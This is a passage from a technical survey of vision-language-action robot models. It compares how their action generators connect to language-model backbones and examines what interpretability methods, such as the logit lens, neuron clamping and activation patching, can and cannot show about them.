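Developers use different sign conventions for the velocity. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) train the network to predict ε − A, the direction from the action to the noise. Anyone comparing velocities from two models has to check each model's convention.

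### Layer-coupled expert models

*π0* (2024) introduced the name "action expert" for a second set of transformer weights. In π0, these weights process both the robot's state and the action tokens. In π0.5, the backbone consists of SigLIP and Gemma, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. The expert has 300 million parameters, 18 layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. Its input is 50 noisy action tokens, one for each future command.

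The two transformers run side by side and meet only in attention. At each layer, the backbone's positions and the expert's positions compute their queries, keys and contents with separate matrices. (Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and contents are the vectors that attention adds up.) The matrices have matching output sizes, so an action token can attend to backbone positions and to other action tokens in the same operation:

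output at action token i = sum over backbone positions j of w(i, j) · c(j) + sum over action tokens m of w(i, m) · c(m)

These weights together sum to 1, so more attention to the image leaves less for the other action tokens. Information flows only from the backbone to the action tokens, because no backbone position can attend to an action token. *Pri4R* (2026) explains this restriction as a way to preserve what the backbone learned before robot training.

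The noise can't affect the backbone, so the backbone needs to run only once per chunk. The expert runs ten times, so each of its layers produces ten different activations for every action token, while the backbone activations it reads stay the same.

The models also differ in how the expert receives τ, which indicates how much noise remains. π0 combines τ with the noisy actions before the first layer. According to *π0.5* (2025), the later model instead uses τ to rescale activations at every layer of the expert. Two of π0.5's passes can therefore differ because of this rescaling as well as because the actions changed.

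SmolVLA's action expert alternates between two kinds of layer. In one, the action tokens receive information from the backbone through cross-attention. In the next, each action token attends only to itself and earlier action tokens. The model has 450 million parameters, with a backbone 960 numbers wide and an expert half that width. Each has 32 layers in the version that Grant and colleagues studied. Like π0.5, the model takes ten passes to produce 50 commands.

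### Separate action transformer models

In GR00T N1.5, the action generator receives only the final output of the vision-language processing. The backbone is Eagle, a vision-language model whose weights NVIDIA keeps frozen. GR00T N1.5 passes the output of Eagle's twelfth language layer through four more self-attention layers. The resulting vectors stay fixed while a 16-layer diffusion transformer generates the action.

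This transformer works on tokens for the robot's state and for 16 noisy future commands. Its layers alternate between cross-attention to the vision-language vectors and self-attention among the state and action tokens. It turns the noisy commands into a finished chunk in four passes. The same 16 layers can work for different robots because small robot-specific networks convert each robot's states and commands into tokens and back.

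The alternation resembles SmolVLA's, but in SmolVLA, deeper layers of the expert read deeper layers of the backbone. Every cross-attention layer in GR00T N1.5 reads the same vectors, the backbone's final output, so early backbone layers can influence the action only through that output.

GR00T N1.7 replaces Eagle with Cosmos-Reason2-2B. Its action transformer has 32 layers, which again alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that, by default, the action tokens can attend to the instruction positions only at every fourth layer. Neighbouring layers therefore differ by design in their access to language, and layer-by-layer comparisons have to account for this.

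Because N1.5 freezes its Eagle backbone, robot training doesn't change what Eagle's layers compute for a given input. If an interpretability method fails on those layers, that training can't be the cause.

### Encoder-fed models

X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters. A vision-language model, Florence-Large, encodes the main camera view and the instruction. A 24-layer transformer with a hidden size of 1,024 then takes the encoded tokens and generates the actions by flow matching.

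GR00T's action transformer reads the vision-language vectors without changing them. X-VLA's transformer instead keeps vision, language and action in one residual stream. The image and text tokens are part of its sequence, so every layer can update them, and their activations can change from one denoising step to the next.

X-VLA also adds soft prompts, learned vectors that don't correspond to any word, to the sequence. Each data source has its own set, which conditions the shared transformer on the kind of robot it is controlling. Each domain has its own output matrix for converting the final action tokens into commands, so researchers have no single output matrix that they could apply to middle layers for every robot.

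Florence lets image and text tokens attend to each other, so the image tokens can already contain information about the instruction when they reach the action transformer.

### Unified denoising models

*DFM-VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts text, images and actions into one sequence of discrete tokens. It turns each of two camera views into 625 tokens, so the images take up 1,250 positions. The action tokens start as random entries from the action vocabulary, and the transformer revises them in 16 passes.

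In each of the first 14 passes, the network predicts a probability distribution over final tokens at every action position. The model samples a prediction from it but usually doesn't adopt it at once. It computes rates for moving from the current token to others that lie closer to the prediction. If these rates add up to λ and the step has length h, the token changes with probability

1 − e^(−hλ)

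With h = 1/16 and λ = 16, for example, the probability is about 63%. A later pass can change the same token again. In the last two passes, the model takes the most probable token at each position. Two such passes gave 98.0% success on LIBERO, compared with 96.8% for none and 96.4% for four.

"Closer" is meaningful only if there is a distance between tokens, and ordinary action tokens have none. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the range from −1 to 1 into 2,001 values and train a vector for each, so that nearby numbers have nearby vectors. An earlier version with FAST tokens reached 96.7% on LIBERO. On real robots, the full model succeeded in 73.3% of 240 attempts and π0.5 in 70.8%, a difference of only six attempts.

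Each pass of DFM-VLA ends in scores over discrete tokens, as in a language model or OpenVLA, but each activation belongs to one of 16 passes, as in a flow-matching model.

HybridVLA uses one language model both to generate discrete action tokens one by one and to denoise a continuous action. The discrete tokens can attend to the noisy continuous ones, so the two versions of an action aren't independent. If a researcher finds the same information at both kinds of position, it may have been copied from one to the other.

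### Models that learn actions in two forms

π0.5 is a layer-coupled expert model when it controls a robot, but for much of its training it was a token-by-token model. Physical Intelligence first trained the backbone to predict FAST tokens, then added a new action expert and trained the two together. During this joint training, the expert can't attend to the FAST tokens. Otherwise it could read off the right answer.

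The reason for the detour is that a new expert starts with random weights. Its early errors send gradients back into the backbone, where they can damage what the backbone already knows. Driess and colleagues reported that π0, which trains without FAST tokens, picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin. Freezing the backbone wasn't a solution in their setup either, as it led to 0% success. (GR00T N1.5 does work with a frozen backbone, so this result doesn't hold for every design.)

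Their remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the backbone and the expert at the same time but with separate learning signals:

loss = loss on text and FAST tokens + α · flow-matching loss

The backbone learns only from the first term and the expert only from the second. To achieve this, Driess and colleagues insert a stop-gradient operation, sg, wherever an action token i reads a backbone position j:

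score(i, j) = q(i) · sg(k(j))

contribution of j to i = w(i, j) · sg(c(j))

The stop-gradient leaves its input unchanged when the model runs, so the expert still receives all of the backbone's information. During training, it sets the gradient from the expert to the backbone to zero, so the expert learns to use the backbone's activations but can't reshape them. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so with the stop-gradient left in place, the estimated effect on the continuous action would be zero for every backbone activation, however large its real effect.

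Driess and colleagues compared this recipe with several alternatives on real robots. In one test, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Another baseline denoised actions with the backbone's own weights, adding only small input and output layers. It followed instructions better than π0, which supports the idea that the randomly initialised expert causes the damage. A model trained jointly without stopping the gradient also followed instructions well if its data included ordinary vision-language examples such as image captions.

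The advantage was less clear on public benchmarks. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO's Long suite, the insulated model scored 85.8%, below OpenVLA-OFT's 94.5%.

*LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, also trains its backbone on FAST tokens before attaching a diffusion transformer. In all these models, the backbone keeps an unembedding matrix that can output action tokens, but the robot follows the continuous commands. Reading the backbone through that matrix may therefore show an action that the robot never performs.

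*Beyond Data Scaling* found that the choice of action head also affects how the backbone organises what it learns. Its experiments paired a four-billion-parameter backbone with several interchangeable heads. With a π-style head and no earlier robot training, the model scored 60.5. Training first with a regression head alone and then switching to the π-style head lowered the score to 55.1. Training with a regression head and a GR00T-style head together raised it to 63.1. The paper's explanation is that a backbone trained with a single head stores action information in a form suited to that head. If so, an interpretability finding about one VLA's backbone may not carry over to another, even if both started from the same vision-language model.

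### Other ways of grouping VLAs

Kawaharazuka and colleagues distinguish seven architectures by whether the model starts from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) and by what kind of action generator it has. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also lists seven types, but the two lists differ.

| Architecture in the review | Example | Closest of the six types |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with discrete action tokens | Gato | Token-by-token |
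| Transformer with a diffusion head | Octo | None |
| Diffusion transformer | RDT-1B | Separate action transformer |
| VLM with discrete action tokens | RT-2, OpenVLA | Token-by-token |
| VLM with a diffusion head | DexVLA | Depends on how the head reads the VLM |
| VLM with a flow-matching head | π0 | Layer-coupled expert |
| VLM with a diffusion transformer | GR00T N1, SmolVLA | Separate action transformer for GR00T N1, layer-coupled expert for SmolVLA |

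The review separates diffusion from flow matching. The distinction matters for speed and training, but both methods need repeated passes, so they raise much the same problem for someone who wants to patch an activation. The review also places SmolVLA with GR00T N1. The six-type grouping puts SmolVLA with π0 because SmolVLA's expert reads the backbone at many depths, so an intervention on a middle layer can reach the action directly. The review has no separate class for regression and puts models that output continuous actions through a small network under its first architecture. It describes HybridVLA as a combination of two classes and π0.5 as another combination.

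*Beyond Data Scaling* sorts action heads into four families, FAST, OFT, PI and GR00T, which match the first four of the six types. Each family is a kind of part that developers can attach to the same backbone, so the families don't cover X-VLA or DFM-VLA, where a single transformer processes the observation and generates the action.

### Designs that fit poorly

Some models combine features of several types. *FASTer* (2025) predicts discrete tokens in blocks instead of one at a time and also has an action expert. The intermediate version of OpenVLA-OFT that predicted discrete tokens in parallel used a single pass, like a regression model, and an unembedding matrix, like a token-by-token model. For these models, the individual structural features are more useful than the type label.

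Policies built on video world models fit the six types less well. A world model predicts what the camera will see next. UniPi, an example from Kawaharazuka and colleagues' review, generates a video of the task from the current image and the instruction. A second network then infers the actions that would produce the movement in the video. The generated frames therefore already contain much of the decision about what to do, and a study of the action generator alone would miss it. Other models, such as GR-1, are closer to the six types because they predict future images and actions in the same transformer.

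A general language model that commands a robot in text is a token-by-token model if it writes the motor values itself, as RT-2 does. If it writes an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and a separate controller carries that out, it isn't a VLA under Kawaharazuka and colleagues' definition. VoxPoser falls between these cases. It uses GPT-4 to help build a map of where the gripper should and shouldn't go, and a conventional planning algorithm computes the movement. Interpretability methods for language models could apply to the first part of such a system, but they can't explain the planner.

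### The six types side by side

In this table, a stream is a set of residual vectors with its own transformer weights. The stream count excludes vision encoders. For X-VLA, it also excludes Florence, which finishes before the action transformer starts. A pass is one run of the transformer that produces the action.

| Type and system | Streams | Passes | Output | Layer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
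| Token-by-token: OpenVLA | One | 7 per command | Discrete tokens, one bin each | Uniform |
| Token-by-token: π0-FAST | One | About 30 per arm for each second of movement | Discrete tokens for a compressed chunk | Uniform |
| Parallel regression: OpenVLA-OFT | One | 1 per chunk of 8 commands | Continuous numbers | Uniform, with attention in both directions |
| Layer-coupled expert: π0.5 | Two | 10 per chunk of 50, after one backbone pass | Continuous, by flow matching | Joint attention to backbone and actions at every layer |
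| Layer-coupled expert: SmolVLA | Two | 10 per chunk of 50 | Continuous, by flow matching | Cross-attention and self-attention alternate |
| Separate action transformer: GR00T N1.5 | Three: Eagle, four added layers, action transformer | 4 per chunk of 16, after one backbone pass | Continuous, by flow matching | Cross-attention and self-attention alternate |
| Encoder-fed: X-VLA | One | Several per chunk | Continuous, by flow matching, with domain-specific output matrices | One 24-layer stack for all tokens |
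| Unified denoising: DFM-VLA | One | 16 per chunk | Discrete tokens that later passes can revise | One stack for all tokens |
| Unified denoising: HybridVLA | One | One per discrete token, plus denoising steps | Discrete tokens and continuous numbers | One stack for both kinds of action |

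## Reading a middle layer as if it were the output

How much the logit lens and weight projection reveal about a robot depends on whether its commands are tokens and what each token stands for.

### Tokens that stand for movements

OpenVLA's unembedding matrix scores action bins as well as words, so a researcher can read a middle layer as a movement. Suppose the 256 bins divide the range from −1 to 1 and carry the numbers k = 0 to 255. Each bin is 2/256 wide, and its midpoint is

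value(k) = −1 + (k + ½) · 2/256

Bin 182 stands for 0.426. If −1 and 1 correspond to 2.56 centimetres backward and forward, the command is to move 1.09 centimetres forward. At layer 20, the lens might rank bin 150 first, which is 0.45 centimetres forward. Repeating this at every layer would show how the forward movement develops, in units a roboticist can check.

The same 256 tokens encode all seven numbers in a command, so bin 182 can mean a forward movement at one position and a rotation at another. Ranking only the action tokens and leaving out the words always produces a movement, even from a layer that has computed none, so researchers should first check how much total probability the action tokens receive. Averaging over bins can also mislead. If a layer splits its probability evenly between bins 60 and 195, the average is zero, a movement to which the layer gives no probability.

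Even a correct reading is provisional. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

In π0-FAST, the top token at a middle layer doesn't correspond to a single movement, because it encodes only part of a compressed action chunk. A researcher would have to read a whole sequence of tokens from one layer and decode it into a chunk, and the decoding might fail. When Li edited π0-FAST's activations in a study described below, the FAST decoder often failed to turn the model's output into actions.

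DFM-VLA is easier to read in this respect, because each of its action tokens stands for one number. But it revises those tokens in 16 passes, so every reading needs a pass number as well as a layer number.

### Readable words beside an unread action

Regression and flow-matching models have no vocabulary for their actions. Multiplying OpenVLA-OFT's final activations by Llama 2's old unembedding matrix still gives a ranked list of tokens, but the robot never uses that list. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, the action expert's vectors have fewer dimensions than the backbone's, so they can't be multiplied by the backbone's unembedding matrix.

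The lens is more likely to mislead on π0.5's backbone, because the matrix fits and the results can look sensible. In ordinary vision-language models, the lens often finds suitable words at image positions. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) describes a plate whose image tokens decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Because π0.5's backbone also learned to predict FAST tokens, the lens could even return a plausible action. That action may match the chunk the expert produces, since the backbone and the expert learned from the same demonstrations, but a researcher has to test this by comparing the two for the same observation.

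A model's words and movements can disagree even when it has no separate expert. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) studies G0.5, a token-by-token model for a two-armed robot. G0.5 writes a short plan that often names a hand, then a token that selects an arm, then action tokens that a decoder turns into a chunk. All of these tokens come from the same weights and vocabulary.

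Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used the Jacobian lens to find the directions for "left" and "right", then swapped the activations' strengths along those directions in the middle and later layers. The swap changed which hand the model's plan named in 45 of 51 cases. In the 35 cases where one arm had originally reached for something, the model never switched to the other arm, though it stopped reaching in 11. Changing the hand in the instruction made the model switch arms in 10 of the 35, so it was able to use the other arm in at least some of these scenes.

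They also took the change in activations caused by a different instruction and split it into the part that the lens reads and the rest. Adding the first part changed which arms moved in 1 of 36 cases, while adding the rest did so in 35.

Part of the explanation is specific to G0.5. Eighteen of its 24 layers are recurrent, meaning they summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, and the action tokens depend mostly on that memory. π0.5 and OpenVLA have no recurrent layers. The experiment evaluated decoded chunks without running them on a robot. It also tested whether lens edits control the arm, not whether lens readings predict its movement. Still, the experiment shows that a shared unembedding matrix doesn't guarantee that a model's words and actions correspond.

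### Finding "slow" and "up" in the weights

Häon and colleagues applied weight projection to OpenVLA and π0-FAST, listing the tokens that each feed-forward neuron's vector promotes most. Their paper often calls π0-FAST "π0", but the flow-matching π0 has no action tokens.

One test of whether robot training had erased the backbone's concepts compared ten random vectors from each layer of π0-FAST with ten from each layer of PaliGemma, the model it started from. A vector counted as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared one. Such patterns were similarly common in both models. One vector in π0-FAST promoted "tough", "strength" and "strong", although the model had been trained to output only actions. Action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer. Further training on robot data from DROID mainly changed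 which action tokens the vectors promoted.

To test whether the concepts affect movement, Häon and colleagues chose a set S of neurons with related top tokens and clamped them, which means fixing their activations at a constant α. In the notation used earlier, where neuron i adds mᵢrᵢ, clamping changes the residual stream by

Δh = sum over i in S of (α − mᵢ) · rᵢ

The simulation experiment compared hand-selected "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA, with ten rollouts on each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. It was repeated with clusters of 10 and 20 neurons and values of α from 2 to 20. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the smallest effect was under a tenth of a standard deviation. The percentages compare fast with slow, so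 they don't measure how far either departs from normal behaviour, and displacement doesn't indicate whether the robot completed its task.

In another test, they grouped neurons automatically and clamped clusters associated with "up". The average displacement along the y axis was 0.098 when the clusters came from all layers, 0.086 from the later half, and 0.007 from the earlier half. Height is usually the z axis, so these figures may not measure upward movement.

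Häon and colleagues ran the physical tests with π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial arm. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that did not mention the variation. In each test, they clamped six neurons at 10.

| | Height test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | put a toy penguin in a basket | put a toy seal on a plate |
| Demonstrations | 75, at three heights | 120, at three speeds |
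| Words used to pick neurons | "low" or "high" | "slow" and "safe", or "fast" and "risk" |
| Rollouts per condition | 10 | 10 |
| Clear effect | "low" gave the lowest paths | "slow" gave the smallest predicted movements |
| Little or no effect | "high" | "fast" |

Clamping six random neurons changed little, which suggests that the choice of neurons mattered. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than clamping. But in the speed test, the model computed both steered and unsteered actions at each step, and the arm executed only the unsteered ones. The test therefore shows that clamping reduced the predicted movement in scenes the robot reached without steering. It can't show whether a steered robot would have moved slowly throughout the task or still delivered the seal.

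Häon and colleagues conclude that concepts such as "slow" have a causal link to actions, but the top tokens of their neurons allow a simpler explanation. One of the six "slow" neurons promoted "slow" and "slowly" but also had four action tokens among its top ten. An "up" neuron in OpenVLA had the action value 0.428, which falls in bin 182 of the example above, as its second-highest token. Clamping these neurons directly raises the scores of those actions, whether or not the model uses the words. The stronger effect of later layers would also fit this explanation. Removing the action-token part of each vector before clamping would be one way to distinguish between the two explanations.

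### Counting neurons by their labels

Grant and colleagues used a similar projection to label every feed-forward neuron in two layers of π0.5's backbone. Each layer has 16,384 neurons.

| Label | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion verbs | 4,231 (25.8%) | 6,606 (40.3%) |
| Objects | 3,660 (22.3%) | 2,907 (17.7%) |
| Gripper state | 998 (6.1%) | 2,989 (18.2%) |
| Direction | not given | 2,223 (13.6%) |
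| Spatial relations | 1,655 (10.1%) | 1,151 (7.0%) |

Grant and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from what the model sees to what it should do. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the counts alone are weak evidence for it. The five labels cover 15,876 of the last layer's neurons, or 97%. A method that labels nearly every neuron may be assigning some to the nearest category even when none fits well. Häon and colleagues required a visible pattern and found some vectors without one.

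The labels aren't always exclusive either. Grant and colleagues used 80 finer labels for OpenVLA-OFT, and its last layer has 7,245 neurons labeled "in" and 6,727 labeled "on". The layer contains only 11,008 neurons, so at least 2,964 must carry both labels.

Two easy controls would help. Repeating the count on the original PaliGemma would show how many "motion" neurons existed before robot training, and repeating it on shuffled weights would show how many labels arise by chance. Neither would establish what the neurons do, and Grant and colleagues report no intervention on them. A stronger test would clamp the gripper neurons, separately clamp a random set of the same size, and compare when the gripper closes. This test is especially important in π0.5, because these neurons are in the backbone and can affect the robot only through what the action expert reads from it.

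### Text latents in π0

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) showed that activations in the backbone can control a flow-matching model even when their nearest tokens are unreadable. For each LIBERO task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and recorded the backbone's activations at the instruction tokens. Li then averaged these activations over all time steps to get one vector per layer and token position. Together, these vectors form the task's "text latent".

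Li then replaced the instruction with spaces and added the text latent to the residual stream. In a second test, Li converted the text latent at an early layer into tokens and gave π0 those tokens as its instruction. The conversion, a variant of the logit lens, picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. Each success rate comes from 100 rollouts.

| Instruction given to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
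|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank, with the text latent added | 94% | 82% | 81% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 1 | 92% | 66% | 98% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 2 | 73% | 19% | 85% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 3 | 56% | not given | 68% |

Most of the decoded instructions made no sense to a person. For "pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate", the text decoded from layer 3 contained "black" and "stove" among unprintable characters and repetitions of "QSize", a name from computer code. Yet the model completed the task in 68% of rollouts on the Spatial suite when given such instructions. The few surviving words may explain much of this success, and testing those words alone would show how much the rest contributes. On the Goal suite, where the scene gives no clue to the task, tokens from layer 2 did barely better than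 a blank instruction.

Li also combined text latents. If T₁ and T₂ are the latents of two familiar tasks, the edit at the instruction tokens simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α) · (T₁ − T₂)

As α rises from 0 to 1 during the rollout, the edit first steers π0 toward task 1, vanishes halfway, and then steers it toward task 2. Li tested the edit on 20 new tasks that combined a familiar grasp with a familiar destination, such as putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. π0's success rate rose from 9% to 83%. Just replacing the first task's instruction with the second's partway through gave a success rate of 69%. Much of the gain therefore doesn't require access to activations.

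The same study also gives a reason to distrust readable tokens. In the Object suite, the target always stands in one of two places. Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner, whatever the object was. π0 still succeeded in 94% of rollouts. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all scored zero. They went to the old location and picked up whatever was there. If a lens on one of these models returns "cream cheese", the activation may represent a place on the table rather than the object.

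### What changes when the output changes

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share a backbone design but produce actions differently, so comparing them can help show which layers the output format affects. Grant and colleagues gave both models the same images, 50 from each LIBERO suite, and compared their average activations at each layer using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

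| Layers (numbered from 0) | Cosine similarity, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 to 0.989 |
| 1 to 15 | above 0.999 |
| 16 to 28 | falls from 0.997 to 0.980 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917 to 0.938 |

Grant and colleagues made the same comparison between four OpenVLA-OFT models, each fine-tuned on a different suite. These models differed much less in the last layer, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992. They conclude that the type of action output changes late layers more than the choice of tasks does.

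This makes sense because each model's last layer has to produce vectors that its own output stage can use. It also suggests that a logit lens using OpenVLA's unembedding matrix would give similar scores for both models in the early layers and less similar scores near the end, where only OpenVLA has to produce token scores.

The early layers may be less alike than the 0.999 similarity suggests. Transformer activations often have a few entries that are very large on every input, and Palnitkar and Kurdydyk found one in G0.5. If two vectors share an entry of 100 and their remaining parts are perpendicular, each with length 5, their cosine similarity is still 0.9975. Averaging over images also hides how each model responds to differences between the images. Subtracting a common average from both models' activations before comparing them would be a stricter test.

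### Replacing the unembedding matrix

For models without action tokens, a researcher can train a new readout or reuse the action head. A new readout is more flexible because the researcher can choose any target for it, rather than using one fixed by the model. For example, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) trains a linear probe on a middle layer to predict how the model's representation of the scene will change over the next few steps.

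Fitting an existing lens to robot data can fail. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk fitted the Jacobian lens to G0.5's own output, hoping to read its action tokens better, but the large shared entry made a quotation mark the top token at 67% to 100% of positions. After they set that entry to zero, a lens fitted on 100 samples revealed the instructed hand at the same layer as the text-trained lens did. They didn't test whether edits based on the new lens could redirect the arm.

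The closest counterpart to the logit lens applies the model's own action head to earlier layers. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this "action lens" on π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict video. Let h(s, ℓ) be the action tokens' activations after layer ℓ in denoising step s. The model's output operations R turn them into a velocity, and one update gives an estimate of the action chunk:

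Â(s, ℓ) = A(s) + Δ(s) · R(h(s, ℓ))

A(s) is the noisy chunk at the start of the step, and Δ(s) is the step size. π0.5 gives 180 readings per chunk (10 steps × 18 layers), and GR00T N1.7 gives 128 (4 steps × 32 layers).

Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful rollout per model on a LIBERO-Object task. For each chunk the model had computed, they reran the model with the same images and starting noise but a different instruction, then measured how far each reading moved. The readings moved least when the new instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, more when it named a different visible object, and most when it was a random sentence. The gaps generally widened in later denoising steps, partly because each step starts from a chunk that the earlier steps have already changed.

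The action lens relies on the logit lens's main assumption, that a middle layer is already in the format the output stage requires. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat its readings as diagnostic rather than as calibrated predictions of the robot's action. The same approach should be possible in OpenVLA-OFT, where every layer has the width the action head requires, and in X-VLA with the output matrix for the right robot. But the late-layer changes that Grant and colleagues measured in OpenVLA-OFT suggest that its action head would fit middle layers poorly without some correction.

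A large response in the action lens also doesn't mean the action moved towards the new target. When Jiang and colleagues named a different visible object and let GR00T N1.7 act in LIBERO-Object, it went for the original object in 96.5% of trials and the newly named one in 1.3%. For π0.5, the figures were 86.5% and 13.0%.

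## Patching activations when the output is a motion

In a patching experiment on text, the measured number M is usually the score of the correct answer. *V-SEAM* (2025), for example, measures how much a patch inside a vision-language model raises that score for questions about images. In OpenVLA, a researcher can still use the score of the bin that matches the demonstration, although a neighbouring bin may work equally well. Models that output continuous commands have no such score, so researchers have to compute M from the movement.

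### What to measure

| Measure | What researchers compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | distance between the new commands and the original or demonstrated ones | whether the change matters for the task |
| Flow-matching loss | squared error of the predicted velocity, given a recorded chunk | good movements that differ from the recorded one |
| Direction of movement | how far the path shifts towards another known path | shifts in any other direction |
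| Task success | share of rollouts that reach the goal | how the robot moved and why it failed |

Action error is the simplest measure. The flow-matching loss is quicker to compute, because it takes only one run of the expert and doesn't require a finished chunk. But if the robot goes around a cup on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, even the best possible network has a loss above zero, and you can't tell from the loss which way the robot would go.

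*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measures direction in π0.5 and two other VLAs with action experts, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Suppose the table holds an apple and a banana, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers compute the gripper's path p from the predicted commands, then obtain a reference path by asking for the banana in the same scene. The effect of a patch is

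E = ⟨p(patched) − p(original), p(reference) − p(original)⟩ / ‖p(reference) − p(original)‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. E is 0 if the patch causes no shift towards the banana and 1 if it causes the full shift. Suppose that at one point on the path, the reference lies 20 centimetres to the right of the original, and the patch moves the gripper 10 centimetres right and 10 centimetres up. E is then 0.5, the same as it would be without the upward movement. To catch such cases, the researchers also measured the root-mean-square distance between the original and patched paths, which includes movement in every direction. The same layers had the largest effects in all three models.

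E is also useful only if the model responds to the instruction. If the robot reaches for the apple regardless of the instruction, the two known paths are nearly the same and the denominator is close to zero. Small random differences can then produce large values of E.

The same kind of intervention can produce different results depending on the measure. Grant and colleagues replayed activations from one task during another and counted how often the robot's movement resembled the first task more than the second. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% when they compared the direction of the action vectors and 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity. The velocity figure covers only the 180 of 270 rollouts with saved paths. For X-VLA, the rate based on action direction was 39.5% across all cases and 99.8% when they excluded near-ties.

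Measures can also disagree because they cover different stretches of time. On the Long suite, 95.8% of π0.5's patched rollouts resembled the replayed task when compared by direction at each step, but only 45.8% did when compared by the shape of the whole path. Grant and colleagues attribute this gap to rollouts that the intervention cut short. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 rollouts.

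### Recorded data and rollouts

In tests on recorded data, a researcher gives the model a saved image and instruction, patches an activation and measures the predicted action chunk. The robot doesn't act on the prediction, so the patch can't affect the next image. This isolates the patch's immediate effect and allows very many tests. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports more than 775,000 patches, all at the first moment of an episode, when both objects are visible and the robot starts from the same state.

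Patching tests that measure only the start of a motion can miss later effects. The layers that determine where the arm reaches may differ from those that determine when the gripper closes. These tests also do not show whether the robot would have corrected an error in a later action chunk.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* follows activation patching with rollouts. In MolmoBot, patching had the largest effect at layer 24 of the backbone's 36 layers. The researchers let the action expert read only that layer and trained the model for another 50,000 steps. Its success rate averaged 44.5% over 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original model and 17.8% for a model that read only layer 12 and had the same amount of extra training. This is good evidence that layer 24 supplies information useful for whole tasks, but weaker evidence about how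 the original model worked, because the extra training could have changed how the expert uses that layer.

Success rates can miss differences in how a robot moves. In a test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts when its expert read all 18 backbone layers, and in 67 when it read only layers 14 to 16. But successful attempts took about 34.9 seconds with the original version and 26.5 seconds with the restricted one. The restriction barely changed the computing time, so the two versions must have moved differently.

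The success rate also cannot distinguish a robot that follows the wrong plan from one that has stopped working properly, but measuring action direction and including a random control can help distinguish them. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's expert with random vectors of the same size, the robot failed in all 50 rollouts. Activations from another task reduced success to 2.6%. But 99.6% of the rollouts with the other task's activations resembled that task in action direction, compared with 22% of those with random vectors.

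### One denoising step or all ten

In π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T, the backbone runs once per chunk and the expert runs several times. *MambaAct* (2026) found that ten denoising steps take 70.1% of the time per chunk in π0.5 and 86.4% in SmolVLA. A researcher who patches layer 8 of the expert therefore has to say which denoising steps the patch covers, and normally takes each replacement activation from the same step of the other run.

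A small example shows why this matters. With ten steps, the final value of one number in the chunk is

final value = starting noise + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

If a patch adds 1 to the predicted velocity, the change in the final value depends on how the network responds in later passes. The table gives this change for three idealised networks.

| Behaviour of the network | Patch at step 1 | Patch at step 10 | Patch at all ten steps |
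|---|---|---|---|
| Later predictions stay the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Every prediction aims at one fixed action | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two actions are possible, −1 and 1, and the noise starts at −0.05 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The first row is simple addition. In the second row, the ideal velocity towards a fixed action a is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time:

v = (a − A) / (1 − τ)

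At the last step, τ is 0.9, so the update adds 0.1 · (a − A) / 0.1, which is the whole remaining distance. This removes any error from earlier steps, so even if the researcher patches all ten steps, only the change the patch makes at the last one remains.

The third row could represent passing a cup on the left (−1) or on the right (1). Without a patch, the number starts slightly below 0 and ends at −1. The patch at step 1 adds only 0.1, but that moves the number above 0, and the later passes take it to 1. The same patch at step 10 comes too late to change the side.

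A one-step patch with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the activation is unimportant, and you can't estimate the effect of patching all ten steps by multiplying the effect of one by ten. Unlike in this example, copying an activation in a real patch changes the velocity by a different amount at each step.

The expert reads the same backbone activations in every pass, so a single backbone patch can affect all ten steps. Comparing that patch with an expert patch at one step would exaggerate the backbone's importance in the first row of the table, but might not in the second. In X-VLA, the action transformer updates the image and text tokens again in every pass, so a patch to those tokens after the first layer must also specify a step number.

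### The starting noise

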